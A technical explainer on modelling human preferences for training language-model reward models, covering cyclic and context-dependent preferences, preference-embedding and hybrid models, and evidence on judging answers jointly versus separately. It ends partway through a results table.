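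B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C. This cycle arises because "about equally accurate" is not transitive. A and B are about equally accurate, as are B and C, but the two small gaps add up to a gap between A and C that the judge can't ignore.

Without the threshold there would be no cycle. A judge who always chooses the more accurate answer, and considers clarity only when accuracy is exactly equal, sorts the answers into a single ranking by accuracy and then clarity. A yes-or-no first feature also gives a single ranking, as with the judges who prefer brevity only when both answers are correct.

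The threshold rule becomes a probabilistic model when used as the selection function in Bower and Balzano's formula. If each point of accuracy or clarity has a weight of log 3 (about 1.1), 75% of judges prefer B to A, 75% prefer C to B, and 90% prefer A to C.

The cutoff doesn't have to be sharp. Suppose each point of clarity adds 1 to the log-odds, while an accuracy gap of one point adds 0.5 and a gap of two points adds 3. Then B leads A by 0.5, C leads B by 0.5, and A leads C by 1. In this example, a cycle requires a two-point accuracy gap to count for more than twice as much as a one-point gap.

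One participant in Tversky's experiments with gambles described choosing the larger prize when the chances of winning were similar and the better chance when they were far apart. Asked whether this rule could lead to intransitive choices, the participant thought not but wasn't sure. Researchers dispute whether individuals have cyclic preferences, and *Transitivity of preferences* (2011) argues that unambiguous evidence for them is lacking.

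### Judging alone and side by side

A second option can also change how people judge the first. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students how much they would pay for a used music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students saw and priced both dictionaries, while others saw only one. Students who saw both offered more for the larger dictionary, and students who saw one offered more for the undamaged one. The evidence for the second difference was weak on its own (p = 0.1), but the change between the two conditions was statistically significant (p < 0.001).

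Hsee's explanation is that some features are hard to evaluate without a comparison. Few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is a defect. Seeing both dictionaries lets students judge the number of entries.

A second study asked 112 students to set a salary for a computer programmer. One candidate had written 70 programs in the required language and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5, while the other had written 10 and averaged 4.9. A later study, with 202 students, used CD players that differed in sound distortion and in how many discs they held. Hsee told half of these students that distortion usually ranges from 0.002% to 0.012%, so that they could interpret a single figure. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) gives the average offers.

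| Option | Seen side by side | Seen alone |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer: 70 programs, grade average 3.0 | $33,200 | $26,800 |
| Programmer: 10 programs, grade average 4.9 | $31,200 | $32,700 |
| CD player, no range given: 0.003% distortion, 5 discs | $228 | $212 |
| CD player, no range given: 0.01% distortion, 20 discs | $204 | $256 |
| CD player, range given: 0.003% distortion, 5 discs | $222 | $222 |
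| CD player, range given: 0.01% distortion, 20 discs | $186 | $177 |

The preferred option changed in the first two cases. Once students knew the range, they preferred the player with less distortion whether or not they saw the other one.

These reversals are not evidence against scalar rewards, because with only two options, one pair of rewards fits the side-by-side prices and another fits the separate prices. People weigh each feature differently in the two settings. The training labels for a scalar reward model usually come from people who saw two responses, so the model can learn how much people value a feature that is hard to judge from one response. After many comparisons it may also learn the feature's usual range, the information Hsee gave the second group of students.

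### Ratings and comparisons as training labels

Hsee's results matter for how developers collect labels. If developers show each answer to a different person and treat the higher-rated answer as the preferred one, they may get the opposite label from the one they would get by showing both answers to the same person. A reader who sees one answer will notice a spelling mistake, but may not notice a missing caveat until another answer includes it. If developers pool the two kinds of label, they train one model on two different sets of priorities.

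What the rater sees matters more than whether the rater gives a number or makes a choice. Hsee asked for prices in every condition, so the form of the response can't explain the reversals. *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?* likewise reports that preferences between gambles depended on whether people saw the gambles separately or together, both when they chose a gamble and when they set a price. A rater who grades two answers on the same screen is therefore still judging them jointly. Raters who see answers one after another fall between separate and joint judgment because they may remember earlier options, as Hsee and colleagues point out.

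People often choose between options shown together but rate options shown one at a time, so both the display and the form of the response differ. Hsee and colleagues describe an earlier experiment about settling a dispute with a neighbor. One settlement gave the participant $600 and the neighbor $800, and the other gave each of them $500. When participants compared the two, 75% found the first more acceptable, but when they rated settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal split higher.

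People might also judge long answers differently when rating them alone than when comparing them. The four studies in Weaver and Garcia's *The adding-and-averaging effect in bundles of information* found that people tend to average the qualities of an item they see alone and add up the qualities of items they see side by side. For example, a modest job on an otherwise impressive résumé lowers the average but raises the total. If people judge answers the same way, an extra paragraph that is only mildly useful would lower an answer's rating but help it in a comparison.

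### Does comparison distort a stable ranking?

Context dependence in the labels may be an error that a developer should remove. Bower and Balzano take this view because they assume that people have one true ranking of the items, based on all the features, and that seeing two items in isolation distorts it. On this assumption, the three answers with equal totals in the earlier example are tied, and all three 88% majorities are distortions.

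The district data gives this view some support. Kaufman and colleagues asked 40 people to judge 20 pairs. Two people agreed on 54% of the pairs on average, when coin flips would give 50%. Two weeks later, people agreed with their own earlier answers 65% of the time. Kaufman and colleagues then asked new participants to rank 100 districts, including those from the 20 pairs, and checked which member of each pair they ranked higher. Agreement rose to 75% between people and to 88% for the same person two weeks later. One explanation they propose is that pairs let people use a different feature each time, while a full ranking encourages them to settle on one standard.

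They also propose a simpler explanation, that judging pair after pair is boring. Careless answers would reduce agreement even if everyone always used the same features. Participants who ranked 100 districts spent about 45 to 90 minutes on the task, according to Kaufman, King and Komisarchik's *Supplementary Appendix* (2020). Some ranking instructions also told participants that they would do better the closer their order was to other people's, although Kaufman and colleagues report that this wording made no difference among people who knew the subject. A ranking can't contain a cycle, so this method can't show whether a person's preferences do.

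More direct evidence comes from 20 pairs of districts that appear in both the pairwise and the ranking data Bower and Balzano used. In four of these pairs, most people chose one district in the direct comparison, but most rankings placed the other higher. Something about the task changed the result, but this doesn't establish which result was right.

In other cases, seeing the options together corrects a mistake. Hsee (1998) found that when people saw two sets of dinnerware separately, they valued a set of 24 intact pieces more highly than a set with the same 24 pieces, seven more intact ones and a few broken ones. When they saw the sets side by side, they preferred the larger one.

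Hsee and colleagues argue that the better method depends on the purpose of the judgment. Side-by-side comparison usually helps people find the most valuable option, but it can exaggerate differences that they won't notice later. In a shop, a customer may choose an ugly loudspeaker because it sounds slightly better than the one next to it. At home there is nothing to compare it with, and the customer mostly notices that it is ugly. Similarly, people who use a language model usually see one answer without the alternative that a judge compared it with.

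Bower and Balzano use their context-dependent model to estimate the feature weights from the pairwise labels. They then rank the districts by the weighted total of all the features, which is a scalar reward. A developer who shares their assumption would not use a context-dependent model to choose the final answer, because selecting answers with a joint pairwise model trained on the same labels would reproduce the distorted verdicts. But if people still endorse their side-by-side verdicts on reflection, the scalar ranking would discard something they care about. A developer can't tell these cases apart from pairwise labels alone, because the same percentages are compatible with both.

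### A third answer

A joint pairwise model reads only two responses, so it cannot represent the effect of a third. Suppose answers A, B and C have scores for accuracy and clarity of (5,2), (3,5) and (0,3), and judges consider only the feature that varies most among the answers they can see. When they see only A and B, clarity varies more, so they prefer B. C would lose to either answer in a direct comparison, but when it is also visible, its low accuracy makes accuracy the feature that varies most, so judges prefer A to B.

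*Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations With Multiple Alternatives* (2017) reports two studies in which adding a third option changed the preference reversal between joint and separate judgments.

The problem can affect preference data because developers often extract pairs from longer rankings, as OpenAI did. The labelers saw the other responses, but a model trained on the pairs receives only two. Suppose 10% of judges prefer A to B when they see only those two, and 80% do when C is present. If the dataset contains equal numbers of both kinds of label, a joint pairwise model can do no better than predict 45% every time. Predicting both figures would require a model that also takes C as input, such as one that scores all the candidates in a single call.

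## Can a model represent cycles while still reading each answer separately?

Yes, but the model must give each answer more than one number, because a single number per answer can't represent a preference cycle. A preference embedding model reads each answer on its own and gives it a vector, which is a short list of numbers. A fixed formula then computes the log-odds score from two vectors, so the network runs only once per answer, as in a scalar reward model.

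### Two numbers per answer

Suppose each answer i has two numbers, a(i) and b(i), and

s(i,j) = a(i) b(j) − b(i) a(j).

Swapping i and j changes the sign of the score, so order symmetry holds automatically. If b is 1 for every answer, the score reduces to a(i) − a(j), which is the Bradley-Terry model with a as the reward. Cycles become possible when b varies between answers.

Each answer can be drawn as an arrow from the origin to the point (a,b). The score is the product of the two arrows' lengths times the sine of the counterclockwise angle from i's arrow to j's. An answer therefore beats every answer whose arrow is less than half a turn counterclockwise from its own, and loses to every answer whose arrow is less than half a turn clockwise.

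Representing rock-paper-scissors takes three arrows of length 1, one for each answer, at 0°, 120° and 240°. Each answer beats the next one around the circle with a score of sin 120°, about 0.87, which corresponds to a 70% probability of winning. Multiplying every score by 2.54 raises that probability to 90%, which reproduces the cycle that Bradley-Terry training turns into a three-way tie.

The formula can also represent context dependence without a cycle. Take the judges who prefer a short correct answer to a long correct one by 1 in log-odds, and prefer either of them to a wrong answer by 3. The vectors (3, 1) for the short answer, (3, 4/3) for the long one and (0, 1) for the wrong one reproduce all three scores. Bertrand and colleagues show how to interpret such vectors when every b is positive, by rewriting the score as

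s(i,j) = b(i) b(j) [ a(i)/b(i) − a(j)/b(j) ].

They call the ratio a/b a player's strength, and b its consistency in beating weaker players and losing to stronger ones. The three answers have strengths of 3, 2.25 and 0, so a scalar reward would rank them the same way. The long answer's higher consistency raises its lead over the wrong answer from 2.25 to 3.

### The version for language models

Zhang and colleagues use several pairs of numbers per answer and add up their contributions. For a prompt x,

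s(i,j) = Σ λₗ(x) [ aₗ(i) bₗ(j) − bₗ(i) aₗ(j) ], summing over the pairs l.

In matrix form, each pair of numbers has a 2-by-2 block with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), which rotates i's arrow by a quarter turn. The inner product of the rotated arrow with j's arrow gives the term in brackets. A language model reads the prompt and one response, and an added layer converts its final internal state into the vector. Another layer computes the nonnegative scales λₗ(x) from the prompt alone, so a pair of numbers can count for more on one prompt than on another, but its scale is the same for every comparison on a given prompt.

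The designers also rescale each vector to length 1, so no score can exceed the largest scale. During training they divide the score by 0.1 before converting it to a probability. With λ = 1, the rock-paper-scissors arrows then give a probability of 99.98%.

When the length is fixed and each answer has only one pair of numbers, all the arrows end on a circle, so b can't be constant while a varies. The model can then only approximate Bradley-Terry, using arrows that lie close together. A second pair of numbers solves this. The first pair holds the reward and the constant, and the second takes up the remaining length. The second pair points in the same direction for every answer, so it adds nothing to the score.

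### Forerunners in sport and games

The formula predates its use for language models. Shuo Chen and Thorsten Joachims published it in 2016 as the blade-chest model, which predicts the winners of matches. Each player has a "blade" vector for attack and a "chest" vector for defense. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) explains that a player has an advantage when its blade is close to the opponent's chest and its chest is far from the opponent's blade. The model represents rock-paper-scissors when rock's blade is placed at scissors' chest, scissors' blade at paper's chest and paper's blade at rock's chest.

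*A Generalized Model for Multidimensional Intransitivity* (2024) gives the model's two forms:

- Inner product: blade(i)·chest(j) − blade(j)·chest(i)
- Distance: ‖blade(j) − chest(i)‖² − ‖blade(i) − chest(j)‖²

The inner-product form is the embedding formula with all scales equal to 1, where the a's make up the blade and the b's make up the chest. Expanding the squares in the distance form gives twice the inner-product form plus r(i) − r(j), where r(i) = ‖chest(i)‖² − ‖blade(i)‖². So the distance form already combines a scalar reward, r, with a term that can produce cycles.

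David Balduzzi and colleagues developed similar models to evaluate game-playing programs. Their 2018 method, as described by Bertrand and colleagues, rates each player by its log-odds against all the others, subtracts what these ratings explain, and fits pairs of numbers to the remainder. In a 2019 paper, Balduzzi's group introduced the name "disc game" for the model with one pair of numbers per player.

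These methods fit a vector to each player's past matches. A newly written response has none, so Zhang and colleagues train a language model to produce its vector from the text.

### How many numbers are enough?

With enough numbers per response, vectors can reproduce any order-symmetric table of scores. Zhang and colleagues prove this with an explicit construction. For n responses, give each response n pairs of numbers:

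- aₗ(i) is 1 if l = i, and 0 otherwise.
- bₗ(i) is half the score of response l against response i.

When we compare i with j, every term in the formula is zero except those for l = i and l = j. Each of these equals ½ s(i,j), so the total is s(i,j). In effect, each vector contains a label identifying the response and a list of its results against all the others.

A standard theorem of linear algebra, which Bertrand and colleagues also use, gives a smaller construction that needs only n/2 pairs, rounded down. One pair of numbers can therefore match any scores among three responses exactly, and two pairs are enough for four or five.

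The theorem guarantees that suitable vectors exist for a fixed set of responses with known scores, but not that a network can produce them for new responses or that short vectors are enough. Zhang and colleagues tested vectors of two to eight numbers. At eight numbers each, 64 responses have 512 numbers in total, but these give only 476 independent ways to change the scores, because some changes to the vectors leave every score the same. An unrestricted joint pairwise model can set all 2,016 scores independently, one for each pair of responses.

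Cycles also make training harder to analyze. Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, prove that if a model computes the preference probability from two items' parameters and allows cycles, its loss cannot be convex in those parameters. Suppose A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, so the loss for each of these results is below log 2, the loss for a coin flip. Let M be the average of the three items' parameters. Averaging the three matchups gives M against M, which must be a coin flip with a loss of exactly log 2. A convex loss would have to be below log 2 there, because it could be no larger than the average of the three losses.

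Bower and Balzano's salient-feature model avoids this result because its item features are fixed in advance. The loss of convexity matters less for language models, since training a neural network is non-convex even with a scalar reward.

### Why two numbers cannot add a winner to a cycle

Two numbers per answer can represent a rock-paper-scissors cycle among A, B and C, but not if a fourth answer, D, beats all three. D beats only answers whose arrows lie within half a turn counterclockwise of its own, so the arrows of A, B and C would all have to lie in that half turn. But within a half turn, each answer beats all those further counterclockwise, so A, B and C would form a ranking rather than a cycle.

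Bertrand and colleagues prove a more general result about the smallest convex shape that contains the tips of all the arrows. A single cycle runs through all the players if the origin is inside this shape, and there are no cycles if it is outside. They set aside the borderline case, in which the origin is on the edge. The three rock-paper-scissors arrows surround the origin, so it stays inside the shape when a fourth arrow is added. All four answers must then belong to one cycle, so each loses to at least one other.

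A simple rule can produce this combination. Under the threshold rule from Tversky's work, the more accurate of two answers wins if their accuracy scores differ by at least 2, and otherwise the clearer one wins. Suppose five answers have (accuracy, clarity) scores of A = (9,1), B = (8,2), C = (7,3), D = (6,4) and E = (5,5). C beats E on accuracy, E beats D on clarity, and D beats C on clarity, which makes a cycle. A beats all three because it is at least two points more accurate than each of them.

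In *A Theory of Tournament Representations*, Rajkumar, Veerathu and Mir (2021) prove that two numbers per item can reproduce the direction of every majority unless some item beats, or loses to, all three members of a cycle. They checked 114 sets of majority preferences about things like election candidates, sushi and cars, with between 5 and 23 options each. Two numbers were enough for 76 of them. Among the rest, they examined those with up to nine options and found that four or six numbers were enough. These figures include any sets without cycles, and they don't show whether the numbers also match the size of each majority.

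### Adding the scalar reward back

An embedding model that gives each answer four numbers can represent a cycle among A, B and C along with a fourth answer, D, that beats all three. The first pair of numbers arranges A, B and C in a circle and puts D at the origin. The second pair gives A, B and C the same arrow, which makes them equal in that pair, and D an arrow a quarter turn clockwise from theirs, which makes D beat each of them.

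Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, instead reserve a separate number for overall quality. Their hybrid model computes

s(i,j) = r(i) − r(j) + c(i,j),

where r is a scalar reward and c is the embedding formula. It still reads each response separately. Because the vectors have length 1, c is bounded, and a response can beat every member of any cycle if its reward is far enough above theirs.

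The hybrid can represent all ten comparisons among the five answers above. Let each point of accuracy add 0.5 to the reward and turn the arrow a quarter turn counterclockwise, with a scale of 1. The scores then depend only on the difference in accuracy:

| Accuracy lead | Reward difference | Cyclic term | Total score | Share preferring the more accurate answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 38% |
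| 2 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 73% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 92% |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 88% |

In this example, a network that reads each answer separately produces the same majority preferences as a rule based on the gap between two answers. The win percentages are less natural, because a four-point lead wins less often than a three-point lead.

Huang and colleagues support their design with a theorem that pure embedding models need at least four numbers to represent a cycle together with a winner, and that no fixed number is enough for every cycle. The arrow argument confirms the first claim. For the second, their proof takes a cycle whose vectors trace the same circle in every pair of numbers and shows that no further vector can beat all of its members. But this excludes only one way of representing the cycle. Rearranging the vectors as in the four-number construction gives the same preferences,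 up to scale, and allows another vector to beat them all.

A version of the claim holds for more complicated patterns. Rajkumar and colleagues prove that the vector length needed to represent every possible pattern of majorities among n items grows at least as fast as √n, so for any fixed length, some patterns don't fit. In a pattern with the fewest items that doesn't fit, we can choose any item and reverse the vector of each item that beats it. This turns the chosen item's defeats into wins, so it now beats everything. The new pattern can't fit either, because if it did, reversing the same vectors again would represent the original. But removing the winner leaves a pattern that does fit, since it has fewer items than the smallest one that doesn't. For vectors of four numbers, Rajkumar and colleagues give an example with eleven items in a highly balanced pattern and a twelfth that beats them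 all.

The scalar reward removes this obstacle, because if the model can represent a pattern by itself, it can still represent that pattern after we add an answer that beats all the others. In practice Huang and colleagues limit rewards to a fixed range for numerical stability, so the guarantee holds only if that range allows reward differences large enough to outweigh the cyclic term. The hybrid is also a special case of an embedding model with one extra pair of numbers, which hold the reward and a constant. It therefore can't represent more than that model, and its advantage must come from being easier to train.

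### Does the cyclic term contain only cycles?

Huang and colleagues present the two terms as cleanly separating a ranking from cycles, an idea that comes from Balduzzi's group. Let f(i) be the average score of response i against the population of responses. The ranking part of the score of i against j is f(i) − f(j). The rest is the cyclic part, which averages to zero for every response.

The cyclic part can be present even when there is no preference cycle. Suppose the short answer beats the long one by 1, and both beat the wrong one by 3. Counting each answer's zero score against itself, the short, long and wrong answers average 4/3, 2/3 and −2. Subtracting the differences between these averages from the pairwise scores leaves the short answer ahead of the long one by 1/3, the long ahead of the wrong by 1/3, and the wrong ahead of the short by 1/3. "Cyclic" here means any departure from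 additive scores, even one too small to reverse a majority.

The hybrid's embedding term is purely cyclic only if its vectors average to zero. Huang and colleagues found an average of about (0.13, −0.51) in a trained model with two-dimensional vectors. The length of that average is 0.53 out of a maximum of 1, which is far from zero. They acknowledge that the embedding term may therefore capture some of the ranking.

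This doesn't make the model's predictions worse. Subtracting the average from every vector changes the embedding term by a difference of two scalars, and adjusting the reward can offset that change so that every score stays the same. But it means the size of the trained embedding term doesn't measure how cyclic people's preferences are. To measure that, a researcher would first have to center the vectors separately for each prompt, since the separation applies to responses that compete with each other.

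### Tests on artificial cycles

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a trained model can represent cycles. They used UltraFeedback, a dataset with several responses per prompt and separate ratings for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for three responses that form a cycle when the criterion changes from pair to pair. For example, A might beat B on honesty, B beat C on truthfulness, and C beat A on helpfulness. Each of their four datasets leaves out one criterion and contains between 216 and 363 examples.

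The researchers created these cyclic preferences by switching criteria, and no judge expressed them. The model isn't told which criterion applies. The test is therefore about what a model can represent, and it provides no evidence that people have cyclic preferences.

Zhang and colleagues trained both kinds of model from Gemma-2B-it, a small language model, for 50 passes through the data. The embedding model scored 100% on all four datasets, while the Bradley-Terry model scored 62.4%, 61.6%, 50.0% and 62.9%.

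The paper's abstract compares the Bradley-Terry model to random guessing, which describes only the 50.0% result. Any strict ranking of three responses gets either one or two of a cycle's three pairs right. If the test covers all three pairs equally, a random ranking averages 50% and a scalar model can't score above 67%, however it is trained, so scores of about 62% are close to the maximum.

That ceiling depends on which pairs are in the test. Zhang and colleagues report that they tested on the training dataset with different comparison pairs, but they don't explain how they divided each cycle. They probably didn't train on two pairs from every cycle and test only on the third, because a scalar model that had learned A over B and B over C would then get C over A wrong almost every time, and theirs scored 62%. However they split the pairs, the model had already trained on the prompts and responses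 in the test. The perfect scores therefore show that separately computed vectors can store hundreds of small cycles, but not that the model can predict a cycle among new responses. On ordinary preference benchmarks, the embedding model's lead over Bradley-Terry was much smaller.

Huang and colleagues built a similar test that adds a winner to each cycle. For each prompt, they chose three UltraFeedback responses that form a cycle across criteria and a fourth that beats all three on the chosen criteria. Of the six resulting pairs, three include the winner and three are within the cycle.

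Accuracy first rose from about 50% to 75%, the score of a model that always recognizes the winner and guesses within the cycle, and then rose towards 100% as the models learned the cycle. The hybrids, with either two or four numbers plus a reward, reached 75% sooner than an embedding model with four numbers and finished with higher accuracy. Four numbers are enough to represent the pattern, so the difference between these models reflects how easily they learn it.

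An embedding model with two numbers failed to learn the cycles, as the arrow argument predicts. It could get at most five of the six pairs right, or 83%. A scalar reward has the same ceiling, because it can rank the winner first and get two of the three remaining pairs right. Huang and colleagues describe no scalar model in this test, so the test doesn't show how close one would come to that ceiling.

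### What short vectors leave out

The network has to summarize each response in a short vector without access to the response it will be compared with. A few numbers may be enough for cycles based on broad qualities such as accuracy and clarity. It is harder when the verdict depends on a detail that matters only against a particular competitor. To separate the two algebra solutions that differ by a minus sign, the network has to detect the error while reading one solution alone, or record enough about every step for the difference to show up when the formula compares the vectors. A joint pairwise model doesn't have to do either, because it reads both solutions together and can compare their steps directly.

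Longer vectors can hold more detail, and the blade-chest model seems to need them. Makhijani and Ugander note that it performs well when vector length grows in proportion to the number of players, but improves only modestly on Bradley-Terry when the vectors are short. But a longer vector helps only if the network encodes the relevant detail in it. The embedding formula uses only the two vectors, not the texts, so it cannot recover details that the network left out.

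## Does reading two answers together reveal differences that separate scoring misses?

Reading two answers together sometimes reveals differences that separate scoring misses, most clearly on math and coding questions, where two similar answers may differ by one small error. Joint reading does worse on some other questions, and part of its reported advantage has other causes. A judge that scores answers separately often gives both the same whole number, and many comparisons also change the training loss or the amount of computation.

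### How a joint model can find the line that differs

Suppose a prompt asks whether a pump that removes 12 liters a minute will empty a 240-liter tank within an hour while a hose adds 4 liters a minute. Two solutions differ in only one line.

| Solution A | Solution B |
|---|---|
| The tank loses 12 − 4 = 8 liters a minute. | The tank loses 12 − 4 = 8 liters a minute. |
| It is empty after 240 / 8 = 30 minutes. | It is empty after 240 / 8 = 32 minutes. |
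| So the answer is yes. | So the answer is yes. |

A scalar reward model reads B without seeing A, so nothing points it to the second line and it has to check every step. If it misses the mistake, it gives A and B almost the same reward.

When a joint model reaches "32" in B, it can attend to the number that follows the same words in A, which is "30". This mismatch narrows the check from every step to one. The model still has to work out that 240 / 8 is 30, because the mismatch alone doesn't show which number is right.

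If a model reading B alone detects the mistake 60% of the time and otherwise scores the two solutions equally, it picks A 80% of the time, assuming it chooses randomly when the scores tie. If reading the solutions together raises the detection rate to 90%, it picks A 95% of the time.

This example has a perfect scalar reward (1 for a solution without errors, 0 for a solution with an error), so a scalar model that was better at arithmetic could close the gap.

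Separate scoring also ranks near-copies more reliably than the size of its errors would suggest, because it tends to make the same errors on the text they share. If each score has an error of typical size σ and the two errors have correlation ρ, the error in the difference has size σ√(2(1 − ρ)). With a true gap of 0.5, σ = 1 and normally distributed errors, the scores give the right order 64% of the time if the errors are independent and 87% of the time if their correlation is 0.9. Subtracting the scores removes a bias towards a style that both answers share, but it can't reveal a mistake that the model didn't detect.

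Joint reading should help most when two answers share long passages, which give the model many matching places to compare.

### What causal attention rules out

Jiang and colleagues' PairRanker lets every token attend to every other token. Most current language models instead use causal attention, in which a token attends only to earlier tokens. Such a model processes the first answer without any information about the second, so it can compare the two only while processing the second answer or afterward.

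The effect of reading two answers together depends on where the model produces its output. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, trained a joint model that predicts the letter "A" or "B" after reading both answers. Its final position can attend to every token in both, although the model processes the first answer without access to the second. *You Only Judge Once* instead computes each response's score at that response's last token. The first response's score is therefore an ordinary scalar reward, and only the later scores are comparative. With two responses, this doesn't restrict what the model can represent, because the second score can depend on both texts, so the difference between the scores can take any value.

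Running both orders places each answer second once, so averaging the two runs may improve accuracy as well as remove position bias. A judge that writes its reasoning before the verdict can also refer back to details in either answer, because the reasoning comes after both.

### Models trained to read jointly or separately

Early comparisons favored models that read two answers together, but the models compared also differed in training objective. Jiang and colleagues report that PairRanker's rankings of outputs from eleven language models agreed more closely with ChatGPT's rankings than did those of three methods that score each output alone. One of these methods is trained to distinguish the best output from all the rest, while PairRanker is trained on individual pairs. ChatGPT also produced its rankings by comparing pairs, which may favor a model that does the same.

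In *SLiC-HF*, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) trained two versions of an 11-billion-parameter model on 64,000 human choices between summaries of Reddit posts. The version that read both summaries together predicted 73.2% of the choices in a validation set, and the version that read each summary separately predicted 71.3%. The second version was trained to label every preferred summary "Good" and every rejected one "Bad", so a summary that beat a poor rival and lost to an excellent one would get both labels. Bradley-Terry training avoids this contradiction, so the gap may come from the training loss rather than from reading the summaries separately.

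Zhao and colleagues also used each version to train a smaller model that writes summaries. People preferred its summaries to those of an earlier OpenAI system 66% of the time after training with the joint version, and 56% of the time after training with the separate version. Only the 66% result differed significantly from an even split, and people did not compare the two trained models' summaries directly.

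Dong, Xiong and colleagues trained a scalar reward model and a pairwise preference model on the same data, starting from the same 8-billion-parameter language model. They used the Bradley-Terry loss for the scalar model. They tested both models on RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each come with a better and a worse response.

| RewardBench category | Scalar reward model | Joint pairwise model |
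|---|---|---|
| Chat | 99.4% | 98.3% |
| Hard chat | 65.1% | 65.8% |
| Safety | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Reasoning (math and code) | 86.4% | 94.7% |

The only large gain is on reasoning, where small errors are most likely to decide which answer is better. But the two models also differed in learning rate, batch size and output. The joint model used the language model's existing ability to predict the next word, while the scalar model had to learn a new output layer. The team still chose the scalar model for the next stage of their work. Ranking many responses with it takes less compute, its scores are easy to adjust for length, and it performed about as well outside reasoning.

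*You Only Judge Once* matches the two methods more closely by training joint and separate scorers on the same 73,000 examples, starting from models that answer questions about images and videos. With Molmo2-4B as the starting model, joint scoring averaged 64.8% over six benchmarks and separate scoring 54.0%. With Qwen3-VL-4B, the averages were 65.1% and 63.0%, and separate scoring won the three benchmarks that ask for the better of two answers about images. Joint scoring won the two benchmarks that ask for the best of four answers, by 9.2 and 6.9 points, and a video benchmark with two answers.

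The large gap with Molmo2-4B is hard to interpret. Before any reward training, Molmo2-4B averaged 59.7% on the same benchmarks when prompted to act as a judge, so training it to score answers separately made it less accurate. Either this model depends heavily on seeing the answers together, or the training went badly. The joint scorer also did better when the researchers used the two scorers to train Molmo2-4B itself. The model's win rate on a test of open-ended questions about images rose from 54.6% to 60.2% with the joint scorer, but only to 55.8% with the separate one. The Qwen3-VL-4B result shows that separate scoring doesn't always do so much worse than joint scoring.

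The losses also differ: with two responses, the joint scorer's loss is identical to the Bradley-Terry loss, but with more, it trains the scorer to pick the best response from the whole list. The researchers took the 73,000 examples from a full training set in which 35% of examples have more than two responses. Training to choose from lists might explain the joint scorer's lead on the best-of-four tests. When the researchers instead trained the joint Molmo2-4B scorer with a loss that uses the complete ranking, its average fell by one point, about half the gap between methods on Qwen3-VL-4B.

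### The same judge reading one answer or two

Experiments with existing language models avoid differences in training. In *MENLO*, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) had eight language models grade answers for qualities such as fluency, tone and local accuracy in 47 language varieties. Each judge graded answers from 1 to 5, either one at a time or in pairs, and gave each answer in a pair its own grade. The researchers inferred a win, loss or tie from the grades and never asked which answer was better.

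Showing every judge both answers together raised its agreement with people's preferences, by 10.5 to 18 points. GPT-4.1's agreement, for example, rose from 41.7% to 59.2%. The judges' grades also matched human grades better, by 6 to 12 points of macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that counts each of the five grades equally.

A second answer might help by showing the judge what standard to expect. Whitehouse and colleagues tested a version of this idea by giving three graded examples to judges that read only one answer. The examples improved macro-F1 by 1 to 8 points for all eight judges, but changed preference accuracy by less than 3 points in either direction. Knowing the standard therefore explains some of the improvement in grades but little of the improvement in preferences.

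A competing answer gives a judge more specific information than examples do, because it shows what a good answer to the same prompt could include. A judge may notice that one answer lacks a local custom only because the other mentions it. This doesn't require matching the texts line by line. These answers averaged nearly 700 tokens and probably had few matching lines. The human annotators also saw both answers together, which can change how people grade, so joint judging was closer to how the researchers collected the labels.

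Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found a larger benefit using prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. GPT-5 graded each answer separately from 0 to 100 and also compared 7,000 pairs directly. The separate grades tied on 59.8% of pairs, and the direct comparisons tied on 3.9%. With ties counted as half right, agreement with the reference scores was 60.5% for the separate grades and 80.6% for the comparisons. On the 3,662 pairs where the grades tied but the reference scores didn't, the comparisons were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

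Comparing answers lost its advantage in a stricter test with four answers per prompt. Landesberg measured how much of the possible improvement over random choice each method achieved. On 40 prompts, GPT-5 achieved 79.8% by grading answers separately and 68.6% by comparing all six pairs. On 100 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini achieved 26.2% with separate grades and 12.3% with comparisons. The comparisons used more than twice as many tokens as the separate grades. Each pair was judged in only one order, so position bias could not cancel within a pair.

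These samples are small. A larger analysis of 3,741 prompts had favored comparison by 51.3% to 20.7%, although it lacked most of the possible pairs. GPT-5's separate grades did far better on the 40 prompts than in the larger analysis, which suggests that the two tests differed in more than the number of comparisons. The choice of judge can also matter more than the method. On the same 500 prompts with four answers each, separate grades achieved 69.4% of the possible improvement with GPT-5.2 and 18.6% with Llama-3.3-70B.

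### How much of the gain comes from ties?

In Landesberg's results, GPT-5's separate grades were right 75.2% of the time when they did not tie. If finer grades could break the ties with the same accuracy, separate grading would reach about 75% overall, leaving only 5 of the 20 points for joint reading. This rough estimate probably overstates the accuracy of separate grading, since tied pairs are likely to be harder.

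Grading each answer several times can break ties. When Landesberg averaged five grades per answer on 500 prompts, ties for first place fell from 99% to 29%, but accuracy at choosing the best answer rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. A scale with more grades doesn't solve the problem either, because judges leave most of them unused; GPT-5, for example, used about 20 of the 101 whole numbers available.

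Language models also provide more information than the grade they print, because they first assign a probability to each possible grade. Two answers can both receive an 8 even though the next most likely grade was 7 for one and 9 for the other. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) replaced the most likely grade with the average of all nine grades, weighted by their probabilities. On RewardBench, this raised the accuracy of separate grading from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. When the most likely grades tied, the averages picked the better answer about 70% of the time.

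Wang and colleagues also averaged the grades when a judge read two answers together, and they ran each pair in both orders. This comparison largely removes ties while keeping the model and output format the same.

| Judge | Math and code: separate | Math and code: joint | Hard chat: separate | Hard chat: joint | All: separate | All: joint |
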